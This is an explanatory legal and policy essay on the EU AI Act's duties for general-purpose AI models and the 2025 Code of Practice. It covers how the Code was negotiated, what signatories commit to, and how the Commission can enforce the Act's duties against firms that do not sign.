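# Statute or Negotiated Code for General-Purpose AI, and How to Enforce Rules Against Firms That Do Not Sign

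## What lies between a binding law and a voluntary code?

A general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can draft a contract, debug a program and answer questions about virology. Many firms build products on models that another firm developed. To limit the harm from these models, governments can pass a law that binds every developer or invite developers to sign a voluntary code. The European Union did both. Its AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, places a few short duties on developers. The voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 describes in far more detail how to meet those duties.

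Article 3 of the Act defines the basic terms. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current text, includes the definitions. A general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A provider is a firm that develops such a model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. The firm can be headquartered anywhere, so a Californian company that offers a model in the EU is a provider.

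The Act places heavier duties on providers whose models carry "systemic risk". This covers large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society that arises specifically from the abilities of the most advanced models. Such risk cannot be measured directly, so the Act uses computing power as a stand-in and presumes systemic risk once training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), that threshold covered every frontier model at the time. In a press release quoted by ASIS International, the European Commission, the EU's executive, gave the example of a model that might lower the barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons.

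Every provider must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. A provider whose model carries systemic risk must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risk, and report serious incidents. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises compliance with these obligations. Article 3 of the Act treats every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission.

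### Who writes the rule, and whom it binds

AI rules differ in who writes them and whom they bind. A legislature, a regulator, a standards body or the industry may write the detailed rule, and it may bind every firm in the market or only the firms that agree to it. Arguments about AI regulation often merge these two questions by treating the choice as a single scale from "binding law" to "self-regulation".

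In *Regulation's Four Core Components* (The Regulatory Review, 2012), Cary Coglianese, a scholar of regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that any regulation has a regulator, a target, a command and consequences. Self-regulation differs from ordinary regulation only in who the regulator is. An industry body can impose rigid technical requirements, and a government can issue a command so open that each firm chooses both the goal and the method. Knowing who wrote a rule therefore tells us little about how strict it is or whether a firm can opt out.

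Detail and legal force do not always go together in practice either. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) points out that voluntary guidance can explain a practice more fully than a statute does and still carry no penalty. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) catalogued provisions relevant to general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China, and found only 22 percent of them in binding law. Definitions of general-purpose AI clustered in guidance and strategy documents, where precision matters least.

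The two questions yield five main forms:

| Form | Who writes the detail | Whom the detail binds |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed statute | The legislature | Every firm that the statute covers |
| Statute with a regulator's rules | The regulator | Every firm that the statute covers |
| Statute with a negotiated code | Industry, officials and outside experts | Firms that sign; the statute's general duty binds the rest |
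| Statute requiring a plan from each firm | Each firm, for itself | The firm that wrote it; the duty to have a plan binds all |
| Code with no statute | Industry, often at a government's invitation | Firms that sign, and only as a promise |

### One duty in five forms

Suppose a government wants developers to assess and reduce the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. A developer might assess the risk by testing whether the model gives a novice usable help with growing a pathogen, and reduce it by removing some material from the training data or blocking certain answers. Schwab and colleagues list "meaningful uplift" toward such weapons, meaning real added help for someone trying to make one, among the risks that have arrived with recent generations of models.

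Under a **detailed statute**, the legislature writes the tests into the law. It might name a set of virology questions, for example, and set the maximum score a model may get and still be released. The legislature decides in advance what is enough. A firm that refuses to comply breaks the law, and the regulator can prove it easily because it only has to check whether the firm ran the test and what the model scored.

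The legislature may have picked the wrong test. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) makes this criticism of the AI Act, whose process rules let a regulator confirm that testing took place "without exercising any qualitative judgment". How much the required steps improve safety depends on how well the rule-maker predicted which ones would prevent harm. The criticism fits the Act's long rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, better than its rules for general-purpose models, which legislators added late and which *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes as relatively underspecified.

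**Statute with a regulator's rules.** The legislature passes a one-sentence duty and an agency supplies the list of tests. The agency decides what is enough to comply, and it can replace an outdated test without waiting for a new law. A firm that dislikes the result can challenge it in court but cannot opt out, so refusal is a breach, just as it is under a detailed statute. Prabhakar and colleagues note that a statute can create a duty and leave its operation to later rules. The main weakness of this approach is that, until the agency writes those rules, firms have a duty that nobody has spelled out.

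The EU combines **a statute with a negotiated code**, an arrangement also known as co-regulation. Article 55 of the AI Act obliges providers of the most capable models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). That sentence specifies no test or threshold and does not mention biology.

The Code sets a procedure but lets each provider choose its own level of acceptable risk. Signatories commit to specifying criteria for acceptable risk and using them to decide whether to go ahead with a model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that the provider must fix its risk level beforehand, in measurable tiers based on what the model can do, so that it cannot loosen the limit as a launch date approaches. For instance, a signatory might commit to withhold any model that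 can walk a biology student through making a dangerous virus. If tests showed that a new model could do so, the firm would have to add safeguards or hold the release.

The provider first decides what is enough to meet its duty under the Act, and the AI Office later judges whether it has met that duty. A firm that refuses the Code still has the duty. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, gives providers three routes to compliance, and Article 55 repeats them for systemic risk. A provider can rely on an approved code or comply with a harmonised standard. If it does neither, it must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission.

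A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. The EU has relied on such standards since 1985, when it began to limit its product laws to "essential requirements" and leave the technical detail to standards, according to the European Ombudsman. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, describe the procedure. The Commission's request identifies the legal provisions the standard should support. Committees of national delegations draft the text, with an annex that maps each clause to a provision of the law, and independent consultants check the mapping. The national standards bodies then vote. The standard gains legal effect only when the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

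That effect is the presumption of conformity. A firm that follows a cited standard is presumed to comply with the law on the points the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to prove otherwise. The European Commission's *General FAQ* calls this benefit unique to harmonised standards, so the Code does not confer it. If a standard for biological risk existed, a provider that ran the prescribed tests could point to the standard, and the Commission would have to prove that the provider had not complied.

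No such standard exists for general-purpose models. The ones in preparation cover high-risk systems. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, cites their delay as one reason for the changes. For now, a provider either relies on the Code or makes its own case that it complies with the Act.

A law can require every developer to write its own safety plan and follow it. *Management-Based Regulation*, by Coglianese and David Lazer, calls this approach management-based regulation and notes that others had already named it "enforced" or "mandated" self-regulation. Another label is "meta-regulation", which *Regulatory Abdication in Practice* (Coglianese 2020) applies to deliberate efforts to induce firms to create internal rules. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute, comes close to this approach. It covers models trained with more than 10^26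 operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

In the biological case, the plan would describe which tests the firm runs and what result would stop a release, and the firm would decide what is enough. The regulator checks that a plan exists and that the firm followed it. A firm that refuses to write a plan breaks the law, and the regulator can prove this without expertise in virology. However, a firm that writes a weak plan and follows it complies with the law, unless the statute also empowers the regulator to reject weak plans.

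Much of the EU Code also takes this form, since it requires each signatory to write down its own limits. Unlike a planning duty imposed by statute, however, that requirement applies only to developers that choose to sign.

**Code with no statute.** Companies promise to test for biological risk and perhaps to publish what they find. The voluntary commitments that AI companies made around the 2024 summit in Seoul are an example. The companies decide, individually or together, what is enough. A trade association can enforce its own rules, for example by expulsion, but only against its members. A signatory that breaks its promise risks bad press and the annoyance of the other signatories. A firm that never signed can release its model untested unless some other law applies.

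### The enforcement gap

A firm that refuses a code can thus be in one of two positions, depending on whether a statute underlies the code. Without a statute, the firm has no legal duty for a regulator to enforce, however careless its release. Better inspectors and larger fines cannot create that duty, so a law is needed.

A provider that refuses to sign the EU Code, as Meta did, must still comply with the Act. But while the AI Office can check a signatory's conduct against commitments the firm accepted, for a non-signatory it has only the text of the Act and whatever the firm submits. When no detailed text binds the firm or has its agreement, there is an enforcement gap between what the law requires the firm to do and what the regulator can show it failed to do.

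Suppose a non-signatory reports that, by its own tests, its model gives amateurs no real help with pathogens. The AI Office cannot find a breach merely because the tests differ from those in the Code, since the Act expressly allows other means. It has to work out from a one-sentence duty what a sufficient assessment would have contained, then explain where the firm's assessment falls short. The provider must first show that its approach is "adequate", which helps the regulator, but Article 3, which lists the Act's definitions, does not define that word.

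The size of the gap depends on the duty. A provider that publishes no summary of its training content has plainly broken Article 53, whether or not it signed the code, and the AI Office can identify the breach without the code. Compliance is hardest to judge for open-ended duties, such as the one on systemic risk, because competent experts can disagree about how much testing is enough.

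## How did the EU come to pair a law with a negotiated code?

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted uses of AI by risk and included no chapter on general-purpose models. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, added one during negotiations, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from its research service. By autumn 2023 Spain, which then chaired the Council, had made some progress with a tiered scheme that set stricter requirements for more powerful models. In November Germany, France and Italy turned against it. Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm, attributed the reversal to pressure from the three countries' own AI companies and warned that it could endanger the entire Act.

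### "Mandatory self-regulation"

Italy, France and Germany set out their position in a "non-paper", an informal document that governments circulate during negotiations. *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models, then the common name for what the Act calls general-purpose AI models. The three governments argued that the risk lies in how people apply a model, not in the technology itself, so the law should regulate applications. For the models, they wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", built on principles that the G7 countries were drawing up.

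The only mandatory part of this scheme was the model card, a document each developer would have to publish describing what its model can do, where it fails, and how it performed in bias studies and security tests. A governance body could check the cards and would make suspected violations public. There would be no sanctions at first, but if developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements and did not correct the problem, the EU could design a system of sanctions after an impact assessment. The three governments also rejected any separate tier for the most powerful models.

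Parliament wanted the rules for these models in the law itself, according to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*. Brussels Signal's *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on AI rules* (2023) reported that Parliament's officials walked out of a meeting over the change of course. The Commission then offered a compromise text that kept the tiers but, in Taylor Wessing's reading, weakened the rules overall.

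The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. It included the binding duties Parliament wanted, in Articles 53 and 55, and the second tier that the three governments had opposed. Article 56 provided for the codes the governments wanted, but as one way for model developers to meet their statutory duties. The non-paper had proposed self-regulation in place of those duties.

In its 2024 wording, Article 56 also required two public bodies, the AI Office and the AI Board (made up of member-state representatives), to assess whether a code covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and to publish their conclusion. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* reproduces that wording.

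### Thirteen drafters and a thousand commenters

The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code, nine months after the Act entered into force. The AI Office opened the process on 30 September 2024 with an online plenary of nearly 1,000 participants. They included model providers, companies that build on the models, copyright holders, civil society groups and academics, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

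Thirteen independent experts wrote the text, and these participants commented on each draft in meetings and in writing. The AI Office appointed the experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups and required them to have no financial interest in the outcome. One group covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered how to assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how a company should organise itself to manage it. The chairs included Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

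So the Code is "negotiated" in a loose sense. Everyone involved knew that the final text would need the companies' signatures, but the companies did not bargain over clauses with a right of veto.

The European Commission called providers the Code's "main addressees" and invited them to separate workshops with the chairs in each round, in addition to the plenary. The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024 under Chatham House rules, which allow people to repeat what they heard but not to reveal who said it. The Commission promised to share high-level minutes with all plenary participants.

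The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024 and drew 354 written submissions. The second followed on 19 December and drew 336, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The third draft, planned for mid-February, came out on 11 March. The May deadline passed without a final text. Kroet (2025) reported in *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official* that publishers, large technology companies and the US Mission to the EU had all criticised the drafts by that point. The chairs presented an overview of the final text to participants on 3 July, and the Commission published the Code on 10 July, about three weeks before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply.

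### What a signatory has to do

The Code has twelve commitments in three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters contain one each and are open to all providers. The other ten make up the safety and security chapter, which concerns only providers of models with systemic risk.

Under the **transparency chapter**, a provider fills in a standard form describing its model and keeps it up to date. Companies that build products on the model receive the information they need. According to Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office receives the information meant for it only if it asks and states a legal basis. Open-source models are exempt unless they carry systemic risk.

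The **copyright chapter** requires providers to have a written copyright policy and to name people responsible for it. Their web crawlers (programs that collect pages for training) must not get around paywalls and must skip sites known for publishing pirated works. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a policy brief from the European Policy Centre, object that these measures cover little beyond crawling. A company can also get training data from what users post to its own platform.

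The **safety and security chapter** is much longer. Suppose a signatory is training a model that will cross the 10^25 threshold. It first writes a "Framework", which describes how it will test the model, who in the company is responsible for the risk and how much risk it will accept. The Framework must also include an estimate of when the company's models will reach the next level of dangerous capability. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires the company to finalise the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days.

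The company then lists the risks the model could pose and writes scenarios of how each might lead to harm. For biological weapons, it might run an uplift study, which compares how far people get with and without the model's help. It uses the results to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, either as a number or as a label such as "moderate". It then compares the estimate with the limits in its Framework, leaving a margin in case the tests missed something. If the risk is too high, the company has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment before it can go ahead.

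Outside experts must also test the model, with two exceptions summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). A signatory can skip this testing if its model is comparably safe to one already proven safe, or if it made reasonable efforts to find qualified evaluators but found none.

By release day, the company must send the AI Office a "Model Report". The report explains why the company considers the risk acceptable and gives the results of every relevant test, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the launch. The company may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it has already sent an interim one and the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith.

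The full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, also requires a signatory to protect the model against theft until it deletes the model or releases it for download, and to divide responsibility for risk inside the company. Under the Code, a company is presumed to have divided responsibility adequately if, for example, a board committee handles oversight and monitoring falls under an executive who does not also run research or product development.

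Work continues after the launch. The company monitors how people use the model, gives outside evaluators free access to it and, for its most capable models, generally updates the report every six months. It has to report serious incidents quickly, counting from the day it learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model;
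- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

The final commitment covers keeping records for ten years and publishing summaries, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The Code is exact about documents and dates. On how much testing is enough, it relies on words such as "appropriate" and "state-of-the-art".

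### What changed between the drafts

The chairs added key performance indicators to the second draft as preliminary examples. Some were quantitative and others "more qualitative", according to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The indicators would have given the AI Office something to measure signatories against, but the third draft dropped them, and the chairs told participants not to expect them back. The chairs instead "sharpened the reporting Commitments", which leaves the regulator with more reporting to read but fewer measures of compliance. The number of commitments also fell, from 18 in the third draft to 12 in the final Code.

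The list of risks took a less direct path, which Torchio and Goodger trace through all four versions. The first draft named six systemic risks. The second split the list in two, with nuclear risks and loss of oversight among the "systemic risks", and threats to fundamental rights and public security among "additional risks for consideration". Critics objected that this made serious harms such as large-scale discrimination optional. The third draft kept the split but renamed the second group "other types of risks for potential consideration", which made it sound even more optional.

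ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists four risks that every signatory must assess under the final version: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider broader categories, including public health and fundamental rights, and identify any other systemic risks their models pose. The four named risks still get stricter treatment, so Torchio and Goodger go a little too far in welcoming this as the end of the hierarchy. A signatory must set measurable capability limits for each of the four, but may use other criteria for the rest if such limits do not suit the risk. The final text is still stronger than the third draft on this point, because signatories must now look for the other risks.

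Torchio and Goodger count the removal of whistleblower protection among the most notable late changes to the Code. Signatories must promote a "healthy risk culture", and the Code gives not retaliating against staff who report risks to the authorities as one example, but does not make it a commitment. The chairs considered the existing legal protections inadequate, and in a statement published with the final text they asked the AI Office to open a dedicated channel for whistleblowers.

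External testing remained in the code, with an exception for comparably safe models. Torchio and Goodger expect the exception to matter less than it might seem, because AI companies have an incentive to present each new release as different from the last.

### Complaints from both sides

In March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had helped shape the Act were worried that the Commission would water down the rules under pressure from US companies and the Trump administration (Fortune, 2025). On 30 June, days before the Code was final, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest draft. Paul Nemitz had been a director at the Commission until he retired that year, and Amin Oueslati works on European AI policy at The Future Society,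 a nonprofit. They argued that officials had come to measure the Code's success by whether Big Tech signed it, which allowed companies to extract concessions by threatening not to sign.

The Commission had answered a similar accusation two months earlier. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, reported in April that industry had privileged access. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Euronews (2025) that no one had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage.

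That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own account of the process, which gave providers workshops that other participants did not get. Providers needed to discuss measures they would have to carry out, but the workshops still gave them extra access. A denial made in April also cannot settle whether companies saw a later draft that others did not. Five members of Parliament raised that question again after publication, in a letter that Andrews quotes. They complained that most providers had "reportedly" received the full final draft while Parliament was not consulted on significant changes to it. They also objected to late cuts to public transparency and to weaker provisions on assessing and reducing risk.

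It is harder to establish whether the companies' pressure caused particular cuts. The loss of the performance indicators and the whistleblower commitment fits the accusation, but the risk list became stricter and external testing stayed, which does not fit. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the Act and was one of the five, said that providers had "obtained important concessions" and that lawmakers had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. The chairs did not respond to the accusation directly. In their statement they acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", and called their safety chapter the best framework of its kind in the world.

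Industry groups made the opposite complaint. Boniface de Champris of the Computer & Communications Industry Association said the Code was overly prescriptive and went beyond the scope of the Act. He granted that the drafters had streamlined the safety measures but thought the copyright provisions had got worse. Meta gave a similar reason for refusing to sign.

The Code's stated purpose is to help providers meet existing legal obligations "without creating new ones", as quoted in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, a briefing by the law firm Paul Weiss. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that stakeholders had "co-designed" the Code and that it met their needs.

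Neither side can win this argument outright. On external testing, for example, Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models but does not mention outside evaluators, so de Champris can fairly say that the Code goes beyond the article's text. The Commission can reply that a duty stated in one sentence needs practical detail, and that outside testing is a reasonable way to carry it out.

### The adequacy assessments, and the Code since then

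On 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply, the Commission and the AI Board each found the Code adequate, according to Digital Policy Alert's database entry *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported that the Commission concluded the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55. Those findings concern the Code's text, not any company's conduct. Samwald and colleagues wrote in the Code that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act.

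The chairs wanted regular updates, for instance every two years, with emergency changes in rare cases. They were particularly concerned about who would fall under the safety chapter, which they had written for about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise it or find a better test. The Commission has committed to reviewing the Code at least every two years, which puts the first review no later than mid-2027. Signatories will be invited to sign any new version, so existing signatures will not carry over automatically.

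The July 2025 text was still current in September 2026, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Work since then has focused on interpreting it. Signatories meet in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the taskforce discussed the safety and copyright chapters, as CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reported. In October, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret the commitment about who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It offers a legal analysis, priorities for implementing the commitment and a detailed checklist, but does not change the wording.

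## What does signing the Code change in law?

Signing the Code changes how a provider shows that it has met its duties under the AI Act, but does not add or remove any duties. Article 53(4) governs this for the duties of every provider, and Article 55(2), which has almost the same wording, does so for the extra duties on systemic risk. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that the Digital Omnibus on AI rewrote parts of the article on codes but did not change these two paragraphs.

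### The three sentences of Article 53(4)

Under the first sentence, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance with the duties in paragraph 1 of the article. A provider whose model carries systemic risk must also notify the Commission under Article 52, and a provider from outside the EU must usually appoint a representative inside it under Article 54. Neither duty appears in paragraph 1 of Article 53 or 55, so providers cannot rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance with them. Signing also makes little difference to the public summary of training content, because every provider must follow the AI Office's template for it.

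Providers' permission to rely on a code also lasts only "until a harmonised standard is published". It is unclear whether a standard on one duty, say cybersecurity, would end reliance on the Code for all the others. The question is not urgent, because Commission officials are putting off the standards for general-purpose models so that they can test the Code first, according to MLex's *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*.

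Under the second sentence, a provider that complies with one of those standards gets "the presumption of conformity" for the duties the standard covers. Codes do not appear in that sentence.

The third sentence requires providers who "do not adhere to an approved code of practice" or do not meet a harmonised standard to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The "or" is bad drafting. Read literally, it would ​apply this duty to every provider today, including signatories, because no harmonised standard exists. That would make the first sentence useless. The third sentence makes sense only if the duty falls on providers that neither adhere to a code nor meet a standard, which is how the Commission applies it.

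The word "adhere" also matters. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes signing as a way for providers to "signal their intent to adhere". The provider then has to do what the Code asks. Article 56(7) says the AI Office may invite providers "to adhere" to a code, which suggests that adhering includes joining. If so, a company that carries out every measure but never signs would formally have to show alternative means of compliance, though it would have an easy case to make.

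### Does signing give a presumption of conformity?

According to some well-informed summaries, signing the Code changes a provider's legal position. CSET called the "presumption of conformity" a strong incentive to sign. *Navigating the AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the law firm RPC, says that providers that sign and comply with the Code "will be deemed to comply" with the Act's duties on general-purpose models.

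That is wrong, because the Act attaches the presumption to standards, in a separate sentence right after the one on codes. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40* has the same rule for models that meet a standard cited in the Official Journal, and it does not extend the rule to codes. The European Commission (2025) wrote in its guidelines for providers that standards grant the presumption "as opposed to adherence to a code of practice". Other law firms read the Act correctly. Mishcon de Reya's *The General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) notes that the Code provides no presumption, and Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* goes further and denies that the Code provides legal certainty.

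Under the European Commission's *Article 41*, a model that meets "common specifications" also gets the presumption, although according to the Commission's FAQ only harmonised standards provide it. Common specifications are technical requirements that the Commission adopts itself if it has asked the standards bodies for a standard and they refuse, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate. As long as the Commission holds back the standards for general-purpose models, no provider can get a presumption from either source.

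A signatory cannot require the AI Office to disprove its compliance. Even if a provider follows the Code, the AI Office can examine whether its testing was good enough for Article 55. The Code itself states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

In practice a signatory still has a strong position, because the Commission has published its finding that the Code is adequate. The Commission would have to contradict itself to argue that a provider that carried out every measure in full had not done enough. The finding helps much less in the more likely dispute, over whether the provider did carry out the measures. For example, if the AI Office thinks a test fell short of "state-of-the-art", the finding does not settle whether it did, because it covers only the Code's text. The finding also does not bind the Court of Justice, which the European Commission acknowledges is the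 only body that can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### What "approved" means now

The third sentence of Article 53(4) refers to an "approved" code. Until July 2026, Article 56 let the Commission approve a code by implementing act, a binding decision that fills in the details of a law. The Omnibus removed that power but left the word "approved" in Articles 53(4) and 55(2). On a strict reading, no code can now qualify, and signatories would have to demonstrate alternative means of compliance, just as non-signatories do.

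The better reading is that "approved" means "found adequate". The first sentence lets providers rely on any code "within the meaning of Article 56", and the amended Article 56 has only one official check on a code's content. In that check, the Commission assesses whether the code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, taking "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion, and publishes the result. The Commission already used this test before the Omnibus. Its 2025 guidelines refer throughout to a code "assessed as adequate".

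The choice of reading makes little practical difference. Even under the strict reading, a signatory could submit the Code's measures as its alternative means of compliance, and the Commission has already found those measures adequate.

### What the Commission told providers to expect

The Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code. The guidelines do not bind providers or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

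For signatories, the European Commission promised to "focus its enforcement activities on monitoring their adherence" to the Code. The AI Office can use the commitments as a checklist. The Commission also said signatories would benefit from "increased trust" because they are open about what they do.

Non-signatories have to explain more than signatories do, because they must report their measures to the AI Office and explain how those measures meet the Act's duties. The Commission suggested a gap analysis, which compares the provider's measures with those in the Code. This was only an example, and the Act does not mention gap analyses, so a provider could argue directly from Article 55. But AI Office officials will know the Code well and will probably make the comparison themselves if the provider leaves it out.

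The Commission also warned non-signatories that they may get more requests for information and for access to their models for testing, for as long as a model is in use. It explained that the AI Office "will have less of an understanding" of how they comply and will typically need more detail, including about changes to a model after release. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General Purpose AI Models* (2025) calls this "heightened scrutiny". The AI Office also expects every provider of a model with systemic risk to report proactively, whether or not it signed.

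#### The first year

The European Commission promised signatories some leniency until August 2026, but its wording varied. Its FAQ on signing said that if a signatory did not carry out all its commitments immediately, the AI Office would "not necessarily" consider them broken. A separate Commission question-and-answer page is firmer, saying that the AI Office "will not" consider them broken, will assume good faith, and will not reproach the signatory for violating the Act.

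The assurance about how the AI Office would view early shortcomings gave signatories only a limited advantage, because the Commission could not enforce these duties against anyone until 2 August 2026. Non-signatories therefore faced no fines before then either. The assurance still had some value because the duties already applied. The Commission offered non-signatories more general support, inviting any provider that expected trouble complying to contact the AI Office and promising "particular consideration" to firms releasing their first model with systemic risk.

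Signatories and non-signatories have both had to comply in full since 2 August 2026, except for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. Providers of those models have until 2 August 2027, whether or not they signed.

### How a signature counts when the Commission sets a fine

A provider cannot be fined for refusing to sign the Code, but the Code can affect the size of the fine if the provider breaches the Act. *Article 101* of the Act requires the European Commission to take account of commitments "made in relevant codes of practice" when it sets a fine.

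The Act requires the Commission to consider a provider's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine, but does not specify whether they should raise or lower it. In its guidelines, the Commission says that it "may" treat them as a mitigating factor, depending on the circumstances, and only if the provider has implemented them. Neither the Act nor the guidelines give a figure, so a provider deciding whether to sign cannot work out how large any reduction would be.

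A broken commitment might count against a signatory. The Commission can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent infringement. If a company promised in writing to bring in outside testers and then did not, it would struggle to argue that it was unaware of the need for them.

### One duty, two firms

Suppose two firms, A and B, are about to release equally capable models that are good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Only Firm A has signed the Code. Both models carry systemic risk, so Article 55 requires each firm to evaluate its model and to assess and reduce the risk of cyberattacks.

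| | Firm A (signatory) | Firm B (non-signatory) |
|---|---|---|
| What it files | A Framework and a Model Report, with the contents the Code requires | A report on its own measures and why they meet Article 55, perhaps with a gap analysis |
| What the AI Office compares this with | The commitments in the Code | Article 55, with the Code as a reference point |
| What the firm has to show | That it did what the Code asks | That its own means are adequate |
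| What the Commission has to prove before it can fine the firm for breaching this duty | An intentional or negligent breach of the Act | The same |

Now suppose that each firm tested its model thoroughly, but only with its own staff.

The AI Office sees from Firm A's Model Report that no outside experts tested the model. Unless one of the Code's exceptions applies, the report is enough to establish that Firm A has broken the Code.

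The Commission has not yet established that Firm A breached the Act. Article 55 requires evaluation with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm. It does not say who the testers should be, so the Commission would have to argue that outside testing is now part of the state of the art. It would help that other leading developers had committed to outside testing and that Firm A had itself signed the Code.

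Firm B did not sign the Code, so it has not broken a commitment by departing from it. In its gap analysis, the firm might explain that it used an internal team with no stake in the launch date instead of the outside evaluators specified in the Code, and attach the results. If the AI Office finds this unconvincing, it may ask for the team's records or for access to the model to run its own tests. If the Office still thinks the evaluation was inadequate, it has to make the same argument about the state of the art as it did against Firm A, but it cannot cite a commitment to follow the Code.

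So the Commission has to prove the same thing about the quality of the testing in either case. But Firm B has an extra duty at an earlier stage, which Firm A avoids as long as it adheres to the Code. Under Article 55(2), Firm B "shall demonstrate" adequate means of compliance. If it files nothing, or a single page of assurances, it has failed to do that even if its model is safe. The Commission could arguably treat this failure as an infringement in its own right, since Article 101 allows fines for breaching "the relevant provisions" of the Act. That would be much easier to prove than that a cyber evaluation was inadequate.

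Signing matters far less for technical documentation than for the cyber evaluation, because the Act spells out the duty. Every provider of a model with systemic risk must keep this documentation, and an annex to the Act lists the minimum contents, including the model's architecture, how the firm trained it and how much energy that took. The Code supplies a form for this, but signatories do not have to use it, according to LexBlog. The AI Office can check a firm's documentation against the same annex whether or not the firm has signed.

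### Signing in part, leaving, and breaking the Code

A provider can sign only some chapters of the Code, but it then loses the benefit of the Code for the duties covered by the others. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers the duties in Article 55. According to the European Commission's page on the Code, xAI must therefore show by alternative means that it complies with the transparency and copyright duties in Article 53.

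Developers of less powerful models may sign the safety chapter, even though it is not written for them, if they specify which of their models it will cover.

The European Commission says signatories can withdraw "at any time". Its one-line answer mentions no notice period or penalty. A provider that withdraws still has all its duties under the Act and must then show that it complies by alternative means. Anything it has already sent to the AI Office remains useful as evidence for or against it.

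A signatory might also stay in the Code and break it. Article 101 does not list breaking a code as a ground for a fine, even though signing looks rather like entering a contract, since the Commission asks for the signature of someone with authority to bind the provider, such as a senior executive. The listed grounds are infringing the Act, failing to answer a request for information properly, ignoring a measure the Commission has requested, and refusing access to a model.

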